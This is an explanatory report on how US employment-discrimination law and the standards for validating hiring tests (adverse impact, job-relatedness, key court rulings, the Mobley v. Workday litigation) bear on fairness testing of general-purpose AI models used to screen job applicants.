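# Using hiring-test validation standards to test general-purpose AI models for fairness before release

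## How hiring tests are validated, and why a general-purpose model is a harder case

In the United States, an employer whose hiring test screens out one racial group or one sex more than another may have to show that the test is related to the job. Validation means gathering that evidence. Personnel psychologists developed the methods, and four federal agencies set them down in the Code of Federal Regulations as the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). All of the methods start from a known job, but a company releases a general-purpose AI model for many tasks, most of which other people will choose later. The same model may summarise contracts, translate letters and sort job applications. How much these methods can help check such a model for unfairness before its release depends on what a validation study establishes.

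In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) reduces the law to one question about any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the ban on job discrimination, applies the same question to machine-scored résumés. The law firm Seyfarth reports in *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026) that the current EEOC plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, though the liability behind them comes from a statute that the agency cannot repeal.

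### Counting who gets through

The Uniform Guidelines define a selection procedure as any test, score, ranking or other method that an employer uses as a basis for an employment decision. The definition includes casual interviews and unscored application forms. It also covers a program that scores résumés once an employer acts on the scores, but not a model that nobody has yet used in hiring.

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the employer selects. To compare groups, the employer divides each group's rate by the rate of the group with the highest one, and the result is the impact ratio. The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, a set of official questions and answers on the 1978 text, has a worked case. An employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants:

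impact ratio = (12 ÷ 40) ÷ (48 ÷ 80) = 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.50

Under the four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group. The ratio here is well below 0.8. Finding adverse impact does not settle whether the employer has broken the law. The four-fifths rule is also only a rule of thumb, and it is unreliable when an employer hires a handful of people.

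Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer need not validate a procedure that has no adverse impact. The agencies look at the whole hiring process first, and if it selects groups at similar rates, they will not usually ask the employer to justify one component, such as a résumé screen. The duty to validate therefore depends on the results for real applicants in a real hiring process, where the score may be only one stage.

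### Three ways to tie a test to a job

An employer that finds adverse impact and wants to keep the procedure normally needs a validity study. The agencies accept three kinds, all based on information about the job, usually a job analysis (a detailed statement of what the workers do).

A criterion-related study asks whether test scores correlate with job performance. Suppose a warehouse is hiring pickers, the workers who collect ordered items from the shelves. It gives applicants a short test of matching product codes, hires people across the range of scores, and six months later compares each person's score with the number of wrong items they picked. If high scorers make fewer errors, and the relationship is statistically significant at the 0.05 level, the test generally counts as job-related under the Uniform Guidelines. The agencies that issued the Guidelines set no minimum correlation,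 but they warn that a weak correlation from a very large sample will get close review if the test also has a large adverse impact. The warehouse needs enough workers, a wide enough spread of scores, and an unbiased measure of performance. Supervisors who rate the workers must not let the test scores influence their ratings.

A content study justifies a test by showing that it resembles the job, rather than by correlating scores with job performance. A hospital that hires nurses might ask applicants to work out doses from a mock medication chart. Because nurses do this on the ward, the hospital can defend the exercise as a representative sample of the work, and the defence is stronger the more closely the exercise matches the real task and setting. The Uniform Guidelines don't allow this approach for traits such as intelligence, personality, judgment and leadership, because a score for any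 of these is an inference about the person's mind. The same distinction applies to scoring résumés. An employer can justify credit for two years in intensive care by comparing what the applicant did there with what the new job involves, but it could not justify a score for "leadership potential" in this way.

A construct study validates a test of a trait, such as honesty, which is the example in the EEOC's questions and answers. Suppose the hospital gives applicants an honesty questionnaire because its nurses handle controlled drugs. It must show that the questionnaire measures honesty and that honesty is important to doing the job well. The agencies described this work as "both an extensive and arduous effort", and they expect it to include criterion-related studies. They also thought construct validity might hold particular promise where an employer wants to use one procedure for a variety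 of jobs. This is the closest the 1978 framework comes to the claim a model's developer would like to make. But the jobs must share important work behaviours at a comparable level of complexity, and extending the result to jobs outside the studied group requires new research on those jobs.

None of the three studies establishes whether a test is fair. The Uniform Guidelines define unfairness narrowly, as when members of one group typically score lower than members of another without a corresponding difference in job performance. Suppose women score ten points below men on the warehouse's code-matching test. If they pick just as accurately as men, the test underrates them. If they make correspondingly more errors, the test is not unfair in this sense, though it still has an adverse impact. Distinguishing the two cases requires data on job performance as well as test scores.

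### The claim in court

The underlying statute is Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. It lets an applicant sue without alleging that the employer meant to discriminate. The EEOC's text of *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (1964) includes the steps of such a claim, which Congress added in 1991.

The plaintiff must first demonstrate that the employer "uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact". Under the Act, demonstrating this means both producing evidence and persuading the court. The plaintiff must identify the specific practice that caused the impact, unless the parts of the decision process "are not capable of separation for analysis", in which case the court may treat the whole process as one practice.

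The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", which is the purpose of a validation study. An employer who fails to demonstrate this loses. Even an employer who succeeds may lose if the plaintiff demonstrates that another procedure would serve the same purpose comparably well with less adverse impact, and the employer refuses to adopt it. In an example from the EEOC's questions and answers, the existing procedure selects Black applicants at half the white rate and an alternative selects them at two-thirds of it. The employer should switch if the alternative is about as valid for the same job in similar circumstances, even though a ratio of 0.67 still fails the four-fifths rule.

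Title VII forbids employers to adjust test scores, or to set different cutoffs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The alternative therefore has to be a different procedure, or a different way of using the existing one that applies to everyone.

### Validity belongs to a use

The 1978 Uniform Guidelines tie validity to each use of a test, although people in testing, and now in AI, often call a test itself "validated". Under the Guidelines, an employer may select people on their relative qualifications using a procedure validated "for each such purpose for which it is to be used". Even for a single job, evidence that supports pass/fail screening may not be enough to support ranking, and an employer who prefers to rank needs the stronger evidence whenever ranking has a greater adverse impact than screening.

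Some invented numbers show why. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take the warehouse's code-matching test, and 90 men and 80 women reach the pass mark of 50. If the warehouse treats everyone who passed as equally eligible, the impact ratio at this stage is 0.80 ÷ 0.90, or 0.89, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the warehouse instead ranks the same people by score and takes the top 20, of whom 14 are men and 6 are women, the ratio drops to 0.06 ÷ 0.14, or 0.43, well below the four-fifths threshold. Ranking also needs different evidence to justify it. A study showing that people who score below 50 usually fail at the job supports the pass mark, but it doesn't support the assumption behind the ranking, that someone who scores 90 will do better than someone who scores 80.

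Changing the job or the place can have the same effect. According to the EEOC's questions and answers, a procedure may be a valid predictor in one location but not for the same job in another, because the work, the people studied or the measure of performance may differ. An employer can therefore rely on a study done elsewhere only under certain conditions, chiefly that the two jobs are substantially alike. OFCCP, the Labor Department office that monitors federal contractors, has told them that it does not accept a seller's claim that a test is "validated" as evidence of validity.

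In the Uniform Guidelines, the agencies caution that the fairness of a procedure "cannot necessarily be specified in advance", because it depends on both the evidence of validity and how a particular employer will use the procedure. Employers also cannot get the government to approve a validity study ahead of time. According to the EEOC's questions and answers, enforcement agencies will not review validity evidence without evidence of how the employer uses the procedure and how that use affects each group. This is a rule about enforcement, so early evidence could still be worth having, but it means the framework has no way to certify that a test is fair before anyone has used it.

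### One model, two employers

Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, define general-purpose AI as AI that can be applied to a wide range of tasks, many of which its makers may not foresee during development. They considered the kind of target a hiring specialist would try first, selection rates within 80% of each other, but declined to prescribe it because the context is missing. They instead ask for disclosure about who is using a model, and for evaluation by both the companies that supply it and the companies that build on it.

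Suppose a developer releases a general-purpose model, and a vendor uses it to build a résumé ranker. The ranker sends the model each résumé with the job advertisement and an instruction to return a score from 0 to 100. A hospital and a warehouse both buy the ranker.

| | Hospital | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Nurse | Picker |
| Applicant pool | 200 licensed nurses | Several hundred local applicants, few with formal qualifications |
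| Cutoff | Interviews the 20 highest scorers | Rejects anyone below 40 |
| Performance measure | Medication errors, supervisors' ratings | Picking errors, attendance |
| Responsible user | The hospital | The warehouse |

At release, the developer cannot fill in any of that table. There is no applicant pool or cutoff, so the developer cannot calculate selection rates or an impact ratio. It could make up a thousand résumés and choose a cutoff, but the ratio would describe only the made-up pool. A content study is impossible because there is no job to analyse. The developer also has no measure of job performance, so it cannot check whether scores correlate with good work, or whether a score gap between groups reflects a real difference or a test that underrates one group.

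Suppose the developer finds before release that the model tends to score a résumé five points lower if it has a two-year career gap, and that women's résumés more often have such gaps. At the warehouse, nearly everyone scores above 60 and the cutoff is 40, so the five points change nobody's outcome. At the hospital, the best 60 applicants all score between 88 and 95, so five points will often decide who gets an interview. The hospital might conceivably defend the penalty if its own data showed that nurses who have been away from the ward for two years make more medication errors. The developer can't tell from the model alone whether the penalty will be harmless, as at the warehouse, or possibly unlawful, as at the hospital.

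Responsibility divides in a similar way. A "user" in the Uniform Guidelines is an employer, labour organisation, employment agency or licensing board that bases employment decisions on a selection procedure. With an ordinary test, the employer can usually assemble the evidence, since it knows the job, keeps the applicant records and sees how new hires perform. In the example, the hospital has those records, but the vendor wrote the instruction that produces the scores and may never learn who performed well. The developer, who alone can alter the model before release, has neither the records nor the instruction.

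The developer of a general-purpose model is in some ways like a test publisher. Publishers also sell one product to many employers they have never met, and the Uniform Guidelines allow for this. They have a professional obligation to provide evidence of validity, and the agencies expected test developers to carry out some of the fairness studies that small employers could not manage. A model's developer is also better placed than any hospital to study how its model scores applicants. But a publisher knows that its product is a test, usually knows what sort of work it is for, and fixes the questions and the scoring, so that employers can give it under the standardised conditions the agencies call for. The vendor in the example can rewrite its instruction next week and get different scores from the same résumés. Even with a conventional test, the employer remains responsible for showing that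 its use of the test suits the job.

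## What courts have accepted and rejected as validation

An employer usually learns whether its validity study is good enough only when someone sues and a judge rules on it. Judges have made such rulings since 1971. In several cases, a publisher or government agency had written the disputed test for many jobs or employers, so the rulings are a fair guide to how far evidence about one use of a model could support another.

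### General ability tests and particular jobs

Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma or a pass on general ability tests for jobs outside its lowest-paid department. It introduced the tests on the day Title VII took effect. Black workers met the requirements much less often than white workers. According to the North Carolina African American Heritage Commission's *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the company did not intend the requirements to measure anyone's ability to learn or perform a particular job. In court, it had no study to support them, only its belief that they would improve the workforce in general.

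In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the company, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Court held that an employer whose test disadvantages a group must show that the test has "a manifest relationship to the employment in question". The test must measure people for a job, not just their general ability. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel calls this reading of Title VII controversial in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), but accepts that Congress acquiesced in it in 1991.

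Four years later, in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Court had a validation study to judge. It came from a paper mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, that had reserved its skilled jobs for white workers until 1964. The mill then let Black workers transfer into those jobs if they passed two tests, the Beta (nonverbal intelligence) and the Wonderlic (verbal facility), but few did. The company had taken its Wonderlic pass mark of 18 from a national norm without checking it against the mill's work. Some white employees already in high-ranking jobs could not pass the tests either.

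Four months before the trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist. He spent half a day at the plant and designed a study, which plant officials carried out without his supervision. It covered 105 employees, four of them Black, in ten groups of jobs near the top of the promotion ladders. Two supervisors who had not seen the test scores compared the employees in each group and judged who did the better job. The psychologist found statistically significant correlations between their rankings and the scores for some tests in some groups. The trial judge accepted this as proof that the tests were job-related. The Supreme Court disagreed and found four defects.

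The company was using the tests for jobs in which nobody had shown that they worked. Beta scores correlated with the rankings in only three groups. The Wonderlic had two forms that were supposed to be interchangeable, but in four groups only one form correlated with the rankings, and in two groups neither did. Under the EEOC guidelines of the time, an employer could extend a result to an unstudied job only if there were "no significant differences" between the jobs. The psychologist had no basis for saying this was true, because he had grouped the jobs by their place on the job ladder and had never analysed the skills they required. The Court thought the uneven results suggested that the jobs did differ significantly.

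The measure of performance was also too vague. Supervisors compared people who did different jobs, and their only standard was who "did a better job". The Court could not tell what criteria they used, or whether they all used the same ones.

The company used the tests to hire for entry-level jobs, but it had mostly studied workers in senior ones. High scores among the best senior workers do not establish the minimum that a newcomer needs, unless nearly all newcomers rise to the senior jobs within a reasonable time. The workers studied were also experienced and almost all white, while the applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and in many cases not white. The Court recognised that past segregation had probably made it impossible to report separate results for Black senior employees. Under the guidelines, the company could therefore claim only provisional compliance until it could include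 minority workers.

All four defects were in the company's validation study rather than in the tests, so the company would have lost even with a perfectly reliable test. The Supreme Court did not ban the tests, and it left the trial judge free to authorise their provisional use while the company attempted a better study.

### Training results as a substitute for job performance

The police department of Washington, D.C. required recruits to score at least 40 out of 80 on Test 21, a vocabulary and reading test that the Civil Service Commission had developed for use across the federal government. Black applicants failed it at about four times the rate of white applicants. A Commission researcher found that scores correlated with results in the department's 17-week training course. Other psychologists confirmed the correlation, and one of them found that it held for both Black and white recruits.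 Nobody had compared the scores with officers' later job performance.

*Washington v. Davis* (1976) is best known for holding that unequal results alone do not violate the Constitution, but the Supreme Court also ruled on the validation evidence for a verbal test given to police recruits. Title VII did not formally apply, but the parties had argued over similar standards, and the Court held that the test met them. It reasoned that some verbal skill would help recruits get through the training course, and that the course was sensible preparation for police work. It was therefore enough that the test was related to the training, whether or not it also predicted performance as an officer.

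The federal government's lawyers, who were defending the test, doubted this evidence and asked the Court to send the case back so that a judge could check whether marks on the course were a good measure of what recruits had learned, and whether the course was closely enough related to the job. The Court declined. The lawyers' doubts seem justified, since a reading test may predict marks on written course exams simply because both require reading, even if neither is related to policing. The ruling lets an employer validate a test against an outcome that it can measure in weeks, but the outcome in this case came from one employer's course for one job.

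Justice Stevens, writing alone, added an argument that the developer of a widely used model might also use. He noted that the Washington applicants were a small fraction of everyone who had taken Test 21, and he presumed that a test used so widely in the federal government was neutral in its effects. Wide use produces more data, but Stevens cited no national results. Without them, wide use is weak evidence of neutrality, since many employers can adopt the same biased test.

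### Tests that many employers share

Black and Hispanic applicants did markedly worse than white applicants on New York City's 1979 entry exam for police officers. The city defended the exam on the basis of its content. The questions tested abilities such as remembering details, filling out forms and applying general rules to particular facts. The case reached the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, as Guardians Association v. Civil Service Commission (1980).

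Public Personnel Law's *Validation requirements for civil service test* (2011) recounts that the court chose a "functional" reading of the Uniform Guidelines over a literal one. A literal reading might have ruled out content validation, because each of these abilities is partly a mental trait. The court allowed it as long as the abilities were no more abstract than necessary and people could observe them in the work. The employer had to show that it had done a suitable job analysis, that the test writers were reasonably competent, and that the test's content was related to the job and representative of it. The scoring also had to identify the applicants who would do the job better.

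The city defended the test's content reasonably well but lost on scoring. It hired in rank order, although thousands of candidates had scores within a few points of one another, and the court required evidence that differences in points reflected differences in job performance. The cutoff was also poorly justified, because the city chose it to yield roughly the number of officers it wanted. The court wanted an independent basis for the cutoff, such as a professional estimate of the ability the job requires or a natural break in the distribution of scores.

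In *M.O.C.H.A. Society, Inc. v. City of Buffalo* (2012), the Second Circuit considered a test shared by fire departments across New York State. Buffalo had asked the state's Civil Service Department for an exam to promote firefighters to lieutenant. In 1998, 133 of 179 white firefighters and 38 of 89 Black firefighters passed it, an impact ratio of 0.57.

Wendy Steinberg, an examiner at the department, had spent three years on the job analysis behind the exam. She listed 190 tasks from fire departments' job descriptions and asked firefighters across the state, except in New York City and Rochester, how critical each task was to their jobs. Of the 5,934 firefighters who received this survey, 2,502 replied. A second survey asked how critical various skills, knowledge and personal characteristics were. Only 68 of Buffalo's 833 firefighters answered the first survey, too few to be reliable on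 their own, and none answered the second.

Black firefighters argued that Buffalo could not justify its test with an analysis that contained so little about Buffalo. The court disagreed, with one judge dissenting. The majority held that an employer's own data would make its case easier, but that the law does not require such data if other evidence shows that the job is essentially the same everywhere. Steinberg provided that evidence by finding a 90% correlation in the tasks that lieutenants in different places rated as critical, whereas officers in other high ranks varied more. Her exam plan was also consistent with those of fourteen large fire departments around the country.

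The decision's reach is limited because the appeals court asked only whether the trial judge had clearly erred, and the plaintiffs had not challenged Steinberg's statistics. They also did not try to show that another test would have served Buffalo as well with less adverse impact, according to a passage of the decision that Fire Law Blog reproduces.

Three years later, in *Gulino v. Board of Education* (2015), a federal trial judge in the same state found two successive versions of another shared test deficient. New York required its teachers, from kindergarten to high school, to pass this general test of the liberal arts and sciences. The judge allowed that all teachers might need some of this knowledge whatever subject they taught, but said a court could not "simply intuit that fact" and the test designers had to establish it through validation. Steinberg had asked lieutenants in many departments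 whether they did the same work, and their answers gave Buffalo a defence that New York, with only a plausible assumption about teachers, did not have.

### One stage in a longer process

Connecticut v. Teal (1982) concerned a written exam for promotion to supervisor in a state welfare agency. Candidates who failed went no further. The state then chose among those who had passed, using other criteria and an affirmative-action programme. The two stages had opposite effects:

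| | Black candidates (48) | White candidates (259) | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Won promotion | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) | 1.70 |

Four Black employees who had failed the exam sued. The state argued that, whatever the exam's effect, Black candidates as a group had come out ahead, as the bottom row shows. The Supreme Court rejected this defence by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete, and that promoting other Black candidates did nothing for those the exam had shut out. The federal agencies' practice of looking first at the whole process guides which cases they pursue, but it does not prevent an applicant from suing over one stage.

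Justice Powell's dissent is partly persuasive. A disparate-impact claim compares groups, so it is odd to find an impact on a group that did better overall. He also foresaw that an employer could get around the ruling by folding the test score into one overall judgment instead of using the test as a pass/fail stage, which would leave no separate stage to challenge.

In Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust (1988), the Supreme Court held that disparate impact analysis applies to subjective decisions as well as to tests. A Texas bank had passed over Clara Watson, a Black employee, for four promotions, each time choosing a white colleague. The bank had no formal criteria and left the choice to its supervisors. If disparate impact analysis covered only tests, an employer could avoid Griggs by adding an interview to a test and calling the final decision a matter of judgment.

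A plurality of four justices added conditions that favour employers. It required plaintiffs to isolate the particular practice responsible for the disparity, though Congress later relaxed this requirement for processes whose parts cannot be separated. The plurality also said that employers need not always produce a formal validation study. Tact and common sense are hard to test, so an employer may be able to justify its criteria in other ways for jobs that depend on such qualities.

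### How much validity is enough

Courts also disagree about how closely a test must fit the job. In Lanning v. SEPTA (1999), Philadelphia's transit authority required applicants for its police force to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. About 12% of women and almost 60% of men passed, an impact ratio of roughly 0.2. The authority had expert studies linking aerobic fitness to police work, and the trial judge accepted them. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent the case back because the judge had applied the wrong standard. The authority had to show that its cutoff measured the minimum qualifications necessary to do the job successfully. It was not enough that fitter officers might well make more arrests, because that reasoning would justify almost any cutoff.

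The standard is demanding, but an employer can meet it. The trial judge ruled for the authority again, and the appeals court affirmed in 2002. By then the evidence included a comparison of job performance on each side of the cutoff. People who had passed the run met a set of job standards 70% to 90% of the time, while those who had failed it met them 5% to 20% of the time. This comparison gave evidence about the cutoff itself, which a correlation across the whole range of scores cannot do.

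The First Circuit, the appeals court for Boston, was more deferential in Lopez v. City of Lawrence (2016). Boston promoted police officers to sergeant in order of their scores, which were based 80% on a written multiple-choice exam and 20% on a rating of education and experience. Black and Hispanic officers objected that the exam tested knowledge of law and procedure and left out much of what a sergeant does, such as leading people. The court upheld the process over one judge's dissent. It accepted the trial judge's finding that the exam and the rating together selected sergeants materially better than random choice would. The officers also failed to prove that an equally valid alternative was available and would have promoted more minority candidates.

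Lanning concerned a physical cutoff and Lopez a ranked knowledge exam, so the comparison is imperfect, but courts following them could judge the same evidence differently. Suppose a hospital shows that nurses with higher résumé scores make slightly fewer medication errors. That might satisfy a court that follows Lopez, but a court that follows Lanning would ask why a nurse with a score of 87 is unable to do the job. The Office of Legal Counsel would require less than either court.

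### Changing a test before and after people take it

New Haven, Connecticut, hired a consulting firm in 2003 to write exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain in its fire department. The firm interviewed and observed officers at work, and it oversampled minority firefighters in its job analysis so that the exams would not unintentionally favour white candidates. White candidates still passed the lieutenant exam at a higher rate. Of the 43 who took it, 25 passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates, which gives impact ratios of 0.54 and 0.34. Under the city's rules, the ten people eligible for the eight vacancies were all white. The city threw out the results because it feared a lawsuit from minority firefighters, and a group of mostly white firefighters sued instead.

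In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. The majority held that the city had intentionally discriminated by discarding the exam results because of the race of the people who did well. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The low impact ratios alone did not meet this standard. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less adverse impact, and the Court found neither.

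The majority distinguished this from what an employer does before giving a test, when Title VII does not stop it from considering how to design one that offers a fair opportunity to people of every race. The consulting firm's oversampling was one such step, and the Court described it without criticism. But once candidates have studied for a test and taken it under published rules, they can legitimately expect the employer not to judge them by race. Some have also earned a place that the employer would be taking away. The statute separately bans adjusting scores by race or sex, whenever the adjustment takes place.

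Testing a model before release seems to belong on the design side of this line. The five-point penalty for career gaps falls more often on women. If the developer removes it for everyone before release, nobody loses a place, because no applicant has competed yet. If the model is released with the penalty, the hospital might rank its 200 nurses, see few women in the top 20, and ask the vendor to run the résumés again without it. The change would apply equally to men and women, but the hospital would be changing the results because of who did well, as New Haven did, and it would need strong evidence that the penalty was unjustified. If the developer had disclosed the penalty, the hospital could have dealt with it before scoring anyone.

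The line between changes made before people apply and changes made after is less clear when an employer, such as a hospital, hires continuously, because a change may come after some people have applied and before others have. Legal scholars also disagree about what a designer may do. Some regard algorithms that take race into account as unlawful and others accept them with safeguards, according to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025), a survey of enforcement cases. The Office of Legal Counsel maintains that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, which would cast doubt on some changes made before release.

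### A model inside many hiring processes

Courts would apply these rulings to what each employer did with a model's output. If the hospital interviews only the 20 highest scorers, the score is a barrier like the exam in Teal, and women it excludes could challenge it even if the hospital ended up hiring men and women at equal rates. Balanced hiring across all the vendor's customers would be an even weaker defence. If the hospital's recruiters merely see the score beside each résumé, Watson still applies, but a plaintiff would have to separate the score's influence from the recruiters' own judgment or show that the two can't be separated. The records the hospital chooses to keep can make separating them much easier or much harder.

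The Buffalo case offers the most promising way to share evidence. A vendor could survey nurses at many hospitals, show that they do essentially the same work, and show that its ranker gives credit for experience of that work. A hospital with little data of its own might then be able to rely on the vendor's study. The developer has no equivalent way to validate the model as a whole. It could assume that reading comprehension or sound judgment matters in every job, but the judge in *Gulino v. Board of Education* refused to make that sort of assumption. And after *Albemarle*, a good result for nurses is not evidence about warehouse pickers unless someone has compared the two jobs.

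Buffalo's exam also changed little between uses. The state wrote new questions for 2002 but kept the same job analysis, content and scoring method, and the Second Circuit agreed that the plaintiffs could not reargue job-relatedness. A vendor that rewrites its instruction or moves to a newer model would at least need to show that the old and new versions score the same résumés alike. Even if the scores agree closely on average, they could still differ near a cutoff.

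Developers can produce some of the evidence that courts look for. Under Guardians, an employer that ranks people must show that differences in score are meaningful. A developer can give the model the same résumé many times, with small changes in wording, and report how much the score moves. If it moves by four points, a hospital has little reason to prefer a nurse with 93 to one with 90. This test could show before release that some rankings are too fine to defend, though it would not prove that a steadier score predicts good nursing.

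Hiring tools can also combine several automated steps, each of which passes its errors to the next. Chien and colleagues examined 15 American enforcement actions over algorithmic discrimination and listed this "cascading" bias as one of five problems on which investigators need better research. The actions included Mobley v. Workday, a pending case about a vendor's screening tool. An employer cannot assume that the supplier of a faulty step will be held responsible for it. In the Gulino case, New York City's Board of Education had to defend the state's test even though the state required the city to hire only certified teachers.

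## Who must justify an AI hiring tool, and by what standard

Employers have usually had to defend the tests they use, including tests that someone else wrote. In Mobley v. Workday, a case in the federal trial court for Northern California, job applicants are trying to hold a software vendor liable for its own tools. No court has yet decided whether those tools discriminate. During the case, the Justice Department has argued that employers need much less justification than they would under the Uniform Guidelines, and the EEOC has moved to withdraw the Guidelines.

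### The vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and that all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday but none of the employers. Workday argued that the discrimination statutes did not cover it because it only sold software.

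In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue. Title VII and the federal age and disability discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company can be liable as an agent if an employer delegates a traditional employer function to it, such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to interview, whether the company uses people or software to do it.

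Lin thought Workday's position would leave a gap in the law. If a vendor sold employers a tool that it knew screened out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers didn't know, they would not have intended to discriminate. Unless the vendor could be held liable, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

Two of Mobley's other arguments failed. Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it found candidates for employers. The EEOC had argued in a brief that it was one, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Lin also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing about a tool's unequal effects is not the same as intending them. This should reassure companies that are wary of testing their own products, since finding a five-point penalty for career gaps does not by itself make a vendor an intentional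 discriminator.

All of this concerned Mobley's allegations. Lin decided that they would be enough if he could prove them.

### One tool at many employers

In the same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join his age claim. The group covers people who applied through Workday since September 2020 and were "denied" a recommendation. An applicant was denied one if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer saw the result or the software rejected the applicant automatically. Lin left the parties to work out which scores count as a recommendation, which is not obvious for one tool that rates the match between an applicant's skills and the job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

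Workday objected that each employer decides whether to turn the AI features on and how much weight to give them. Lin answered that the recommendation system was a single policy, and that the applicants could try to prove its overall effect with statistics covering many employers, even if the effect varied between them. Workday could challenge this later with evidence.

Under this approach, applicants could show adverse impact for a tool as a whole, but validation is specific to each job. If a court in a race or sex case found that a vendor's ranking tool had an adverse impact across all its customers, the vendor might have to justify the tool separately for nurses, pickers and every other job. Nobody has yet ruled on how a vendor would do so. A study of nurses at many hospitals, like the survey that supported Buffalo's firefighter exam, would cover only the nursing part of the claim.

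### Where the case stands

In March 2026, Lin again let the disparate-impact claims proceed and allowed the plaintiffs to revise some of their California and disability claims, according to Law360's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026). In June she let the revised California claims proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday allegedly designs, develops and operates its tools in California.

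She also allowed a disability claim by a plaintiff with asthma who had survived cancer. According to HR Dive, the plaintiff linked her rejections to screening based on medical leave and on patterns of treatment and recovery. Penalizing career gaps could raise the same issue, because illness is a common reason for them.

In July Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age statute, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page. The ruling is open to dispute, as Workday had cited decisions by two other federal appeals courts to argue that only an employer's existing employees can bring such claims.

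In May a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, a ruling that could discourage openness about testing. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results. If other courts agree, a vendor or developer could test a tool under its lawyers' direction and keep the findings from the applicants the tool affects.

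The plaintiffs are now seeking nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. In two filings on 10 November 2026, Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday says there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of those people, and that recruiters at each employer decided whom to reject. It also says that two different companies built the three tools and trained them on different data, which would weaken the claim that there was a single policy.

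Workday points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair challenge on causation but does not settle it, because a list of unsuccessful applications does not give the selection rates for older and younger applicants at either set of employers. The plaintiffs do not seem to have those rates either. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years might be used instead. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

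### Could the reasoning reach a model's developer?

None of these rulings concerns the maker of a general-purpose model, and the agency argument would be hard to extend to one. In her 2024 order, Lin gave the example of an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by birthdate and then excludes everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The provider of the email program that delivers the rejections is not an agent either.

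A general-purpose AI model is only partly like a spreadsheet. A developer would say that it sells the model as a general tool, without knowing what each customer will do with it. But an employer chooses the rule that a spreadsheet applies. When a vendor's ranking tool uses the model to score a nurse's résumé, the model supplies much of the standard as well as the score, so it has more influence on the result than a spreadsheet does.

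But agency also requires delegation, and the hospital delegated its screening to the vendor, which chose the model and wrote the instruction. An applicant would have to persuade a court that the vendor had in turn delegated the screening to the developer, which may never have heard of either company. The applicant's argument would be stronger if the developer sold a hiring product. It might also be stronger if a recruiter pasted résumés into the developer's chatbot and interviewed whomever it picked, since there would be no vendor in between.

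Lin's worry about a gap in the law only partly applies to developers. If a developer secretly built a model to mark women down, the vendor and the hospital would not have intended to discriminate, so a court might look for a way to hold the developer liable. If the model instead penalized career gaps by accident, this problem would not arise, because the women could still sue the hospital for the penalty's disparate impact.

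California law also allows people to sue a company for aiding and abetting an employer's discrimination. Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's first such claim against Workday in 2024. Mobley had to show that Workday knew an employer was breaking the law and gave it substantial help. A developer that does not know who is using its model for hiring would seldom be liable under that test.

### The Justice Department's opinion

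On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC in an opinion that its approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional. The Justice Department said the opinion helps carry out Executive Order 14281, which President Trump issued in 2025 to end the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026).

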